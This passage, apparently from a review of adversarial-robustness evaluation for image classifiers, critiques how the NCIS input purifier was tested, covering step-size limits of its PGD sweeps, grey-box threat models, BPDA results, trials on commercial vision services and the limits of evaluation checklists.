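The accuracies in the FGSM and PGD sweeps are therefore far too high, and the BPDA attack was unreliable on Inception v3. It is not known how much of the remaining 19% would survive an attack with a better gradient.

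### NCIS and a sweep with ten short steps

*NCIS* (Cha, Ko and colleagues, 2021) describes a purifier that smooths the image with a Gaussian filter, then restores lost detail with a small network that predicts each 2×2 patch from the pixels around it. The purifier usually repeats this seven times. The network isn't given the patch it predicts, so it can't copy that patch. An ordinary denoiser trained to reproduce clean images copied its input, including the attack. The X-ray autoencoder was also trained to reproduce clean images and has no safeguard against such copying.

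Their main tests are grey-box, with an attacker who has the classifier's weights but not the purifier. They used ResNet-type networks and a RegNet, so the results don't directly cover VGG or Inception. Their sweep used ten PGD steps of 1.6/255 at every budget. Those steps can move a pixel by at most 16/255 in total, which is enough to cross the whole permitted range only up to ε = 8/255. At larger budgets, the measured accuracy may be too high.

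The results at 16/255 confirm that PGD was too weak. On the undefended ResNet-152, PGD left 6.2% accuracy, while DI-FGSM left 0.4% with the same step size and number of steps. DI-FGSM is an iterative attack that varies the input pattern to help its images fool other models. With the NCIS purifier in front of the classifier, accuracy was 48.1% under PGD and 33.3% under DI-FGSM. Robust accuracy at this budget is therefore at most 33.3%, even against an attacker who doesn't know about the purifier.

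Cha and colleagues also ran a gradient-free attack, Square, but with only 300 queries. It left the undefended network with 38% accuracy at 8/255, so it was too weak to show whether the purifier masks gradients.

In the supplement, Cha and colleagues also used BPDA to attack the purifier, on a tenth of the validation set and with fresh noise added to each input. Accuracy fell from 44.5% to 7.9% for repeated Gaussian smoothing without the network, and from 48.4% to 33.2% for NCIS with five repetitions. But both the filter and the network are differentiable, so an attacker can differentiate through the entire purifier without BPDA. The test also used only ten steps at a single budget, and they mention no averaging over the added noise. The drop for Gaussian smoothing is established, but 33.2% is only a loose upper bound on the accuracy of NCIS under attack.

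### The defender's reply: the attacker doesn't have the purifier

Cha and colleagues argue that the grey-box test is the realistic one, because a company that sells image classification over the internet can keep its purifier on its own servers. In their view, an attacker who could read the purifier would have broken into the whole service, which would be a more serious problem than small pixel changes. Carlini and colleagues accept part of this reasoning, as they hold that an attack outside a defence's stated threat model doesn't refute its claim. The BPDA results therefore don't disprove Cha and colleagues' claim about an attacker who can't see the purifier.

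The reply works only if the purifier meets both conditions for a secret, which are that the defender can replace it easily and that attackers can't discover it through queries. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a defence that fails because it adds the same random vector to every output. An attacker can recover the vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A purifier has trouble with both conditions. The design of NCIS is public, and its network trains on 5% of the ImageNet training images without labels, so an attacker can train a copy and compute gradients through it. Retraining with a new random seed changes the defender's weights but perhaps not much of the network's behaviour. Attacking through one trained copy and measuring accuracy on another would test this. Queries are also a problem, because the service's answers all come from the purifier and classifier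 together, and an attacker can use them in a gradient-free attack without knowing that a purifier exists.

The attacker in the test knows every weight of the classifier but nothing about the purifier. That is also an odd assumption for a commercial service, where both would sit on the same servers. It makes more sense when a company puts a private purifier in front of a public network, such as a standard pre-trained VGG-16.

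Cha and colleagues tested the situation they describe on four commercial services. They computed attacks on five public networks, including VGG-19, and for each service kept 100 images whose five top labels had all changed. NCIS restored the original top label for 13% of the attacked images on Amazon's and Microsoft's services, 20% on Google's and 55% on Clarifai's. It also changed the top label of 22% to 46% of clean images. These results show how NCIS performs against attackers who don't adapt, and they are much less favourable than the curves on public networks.

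Plotting a grey-box curve alongside a white-box one can also mislead. Cha and colleagues report that a network with a purifier in front of it has up to four times the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network with feature denoising. The attacker had full knowledge of the adversarially trained network but didn't know about the purifier, so the comparison doesn't show which defence is stronger.

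### Curves that pass every check

Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect that some completely ineffective defences would satisfy every item, and they note that some of the strongest defences of the time did not.

A curve can look correct but overstate a model's accuracy. Suppose an attack always finds a change twice as large as the smallest one that causes a misclassification. Its curve never rises and reaches zero at a large enough budget, and the attack may still beat every one-step and gradient-free attack the evaluator tries. But the measured accuracy at ε is the true accuracy at ε/2. For model A from the theory section, the measured accuracy at a budget of 12/255 would be 40%, while the true accuracy is 20%.

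Only a certificate can rule this out, and few defences have one. Confidence in the rest comes from other people trying and failing to break them. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that for every ten papers proposing defences, only one set out to re-test existing ones.
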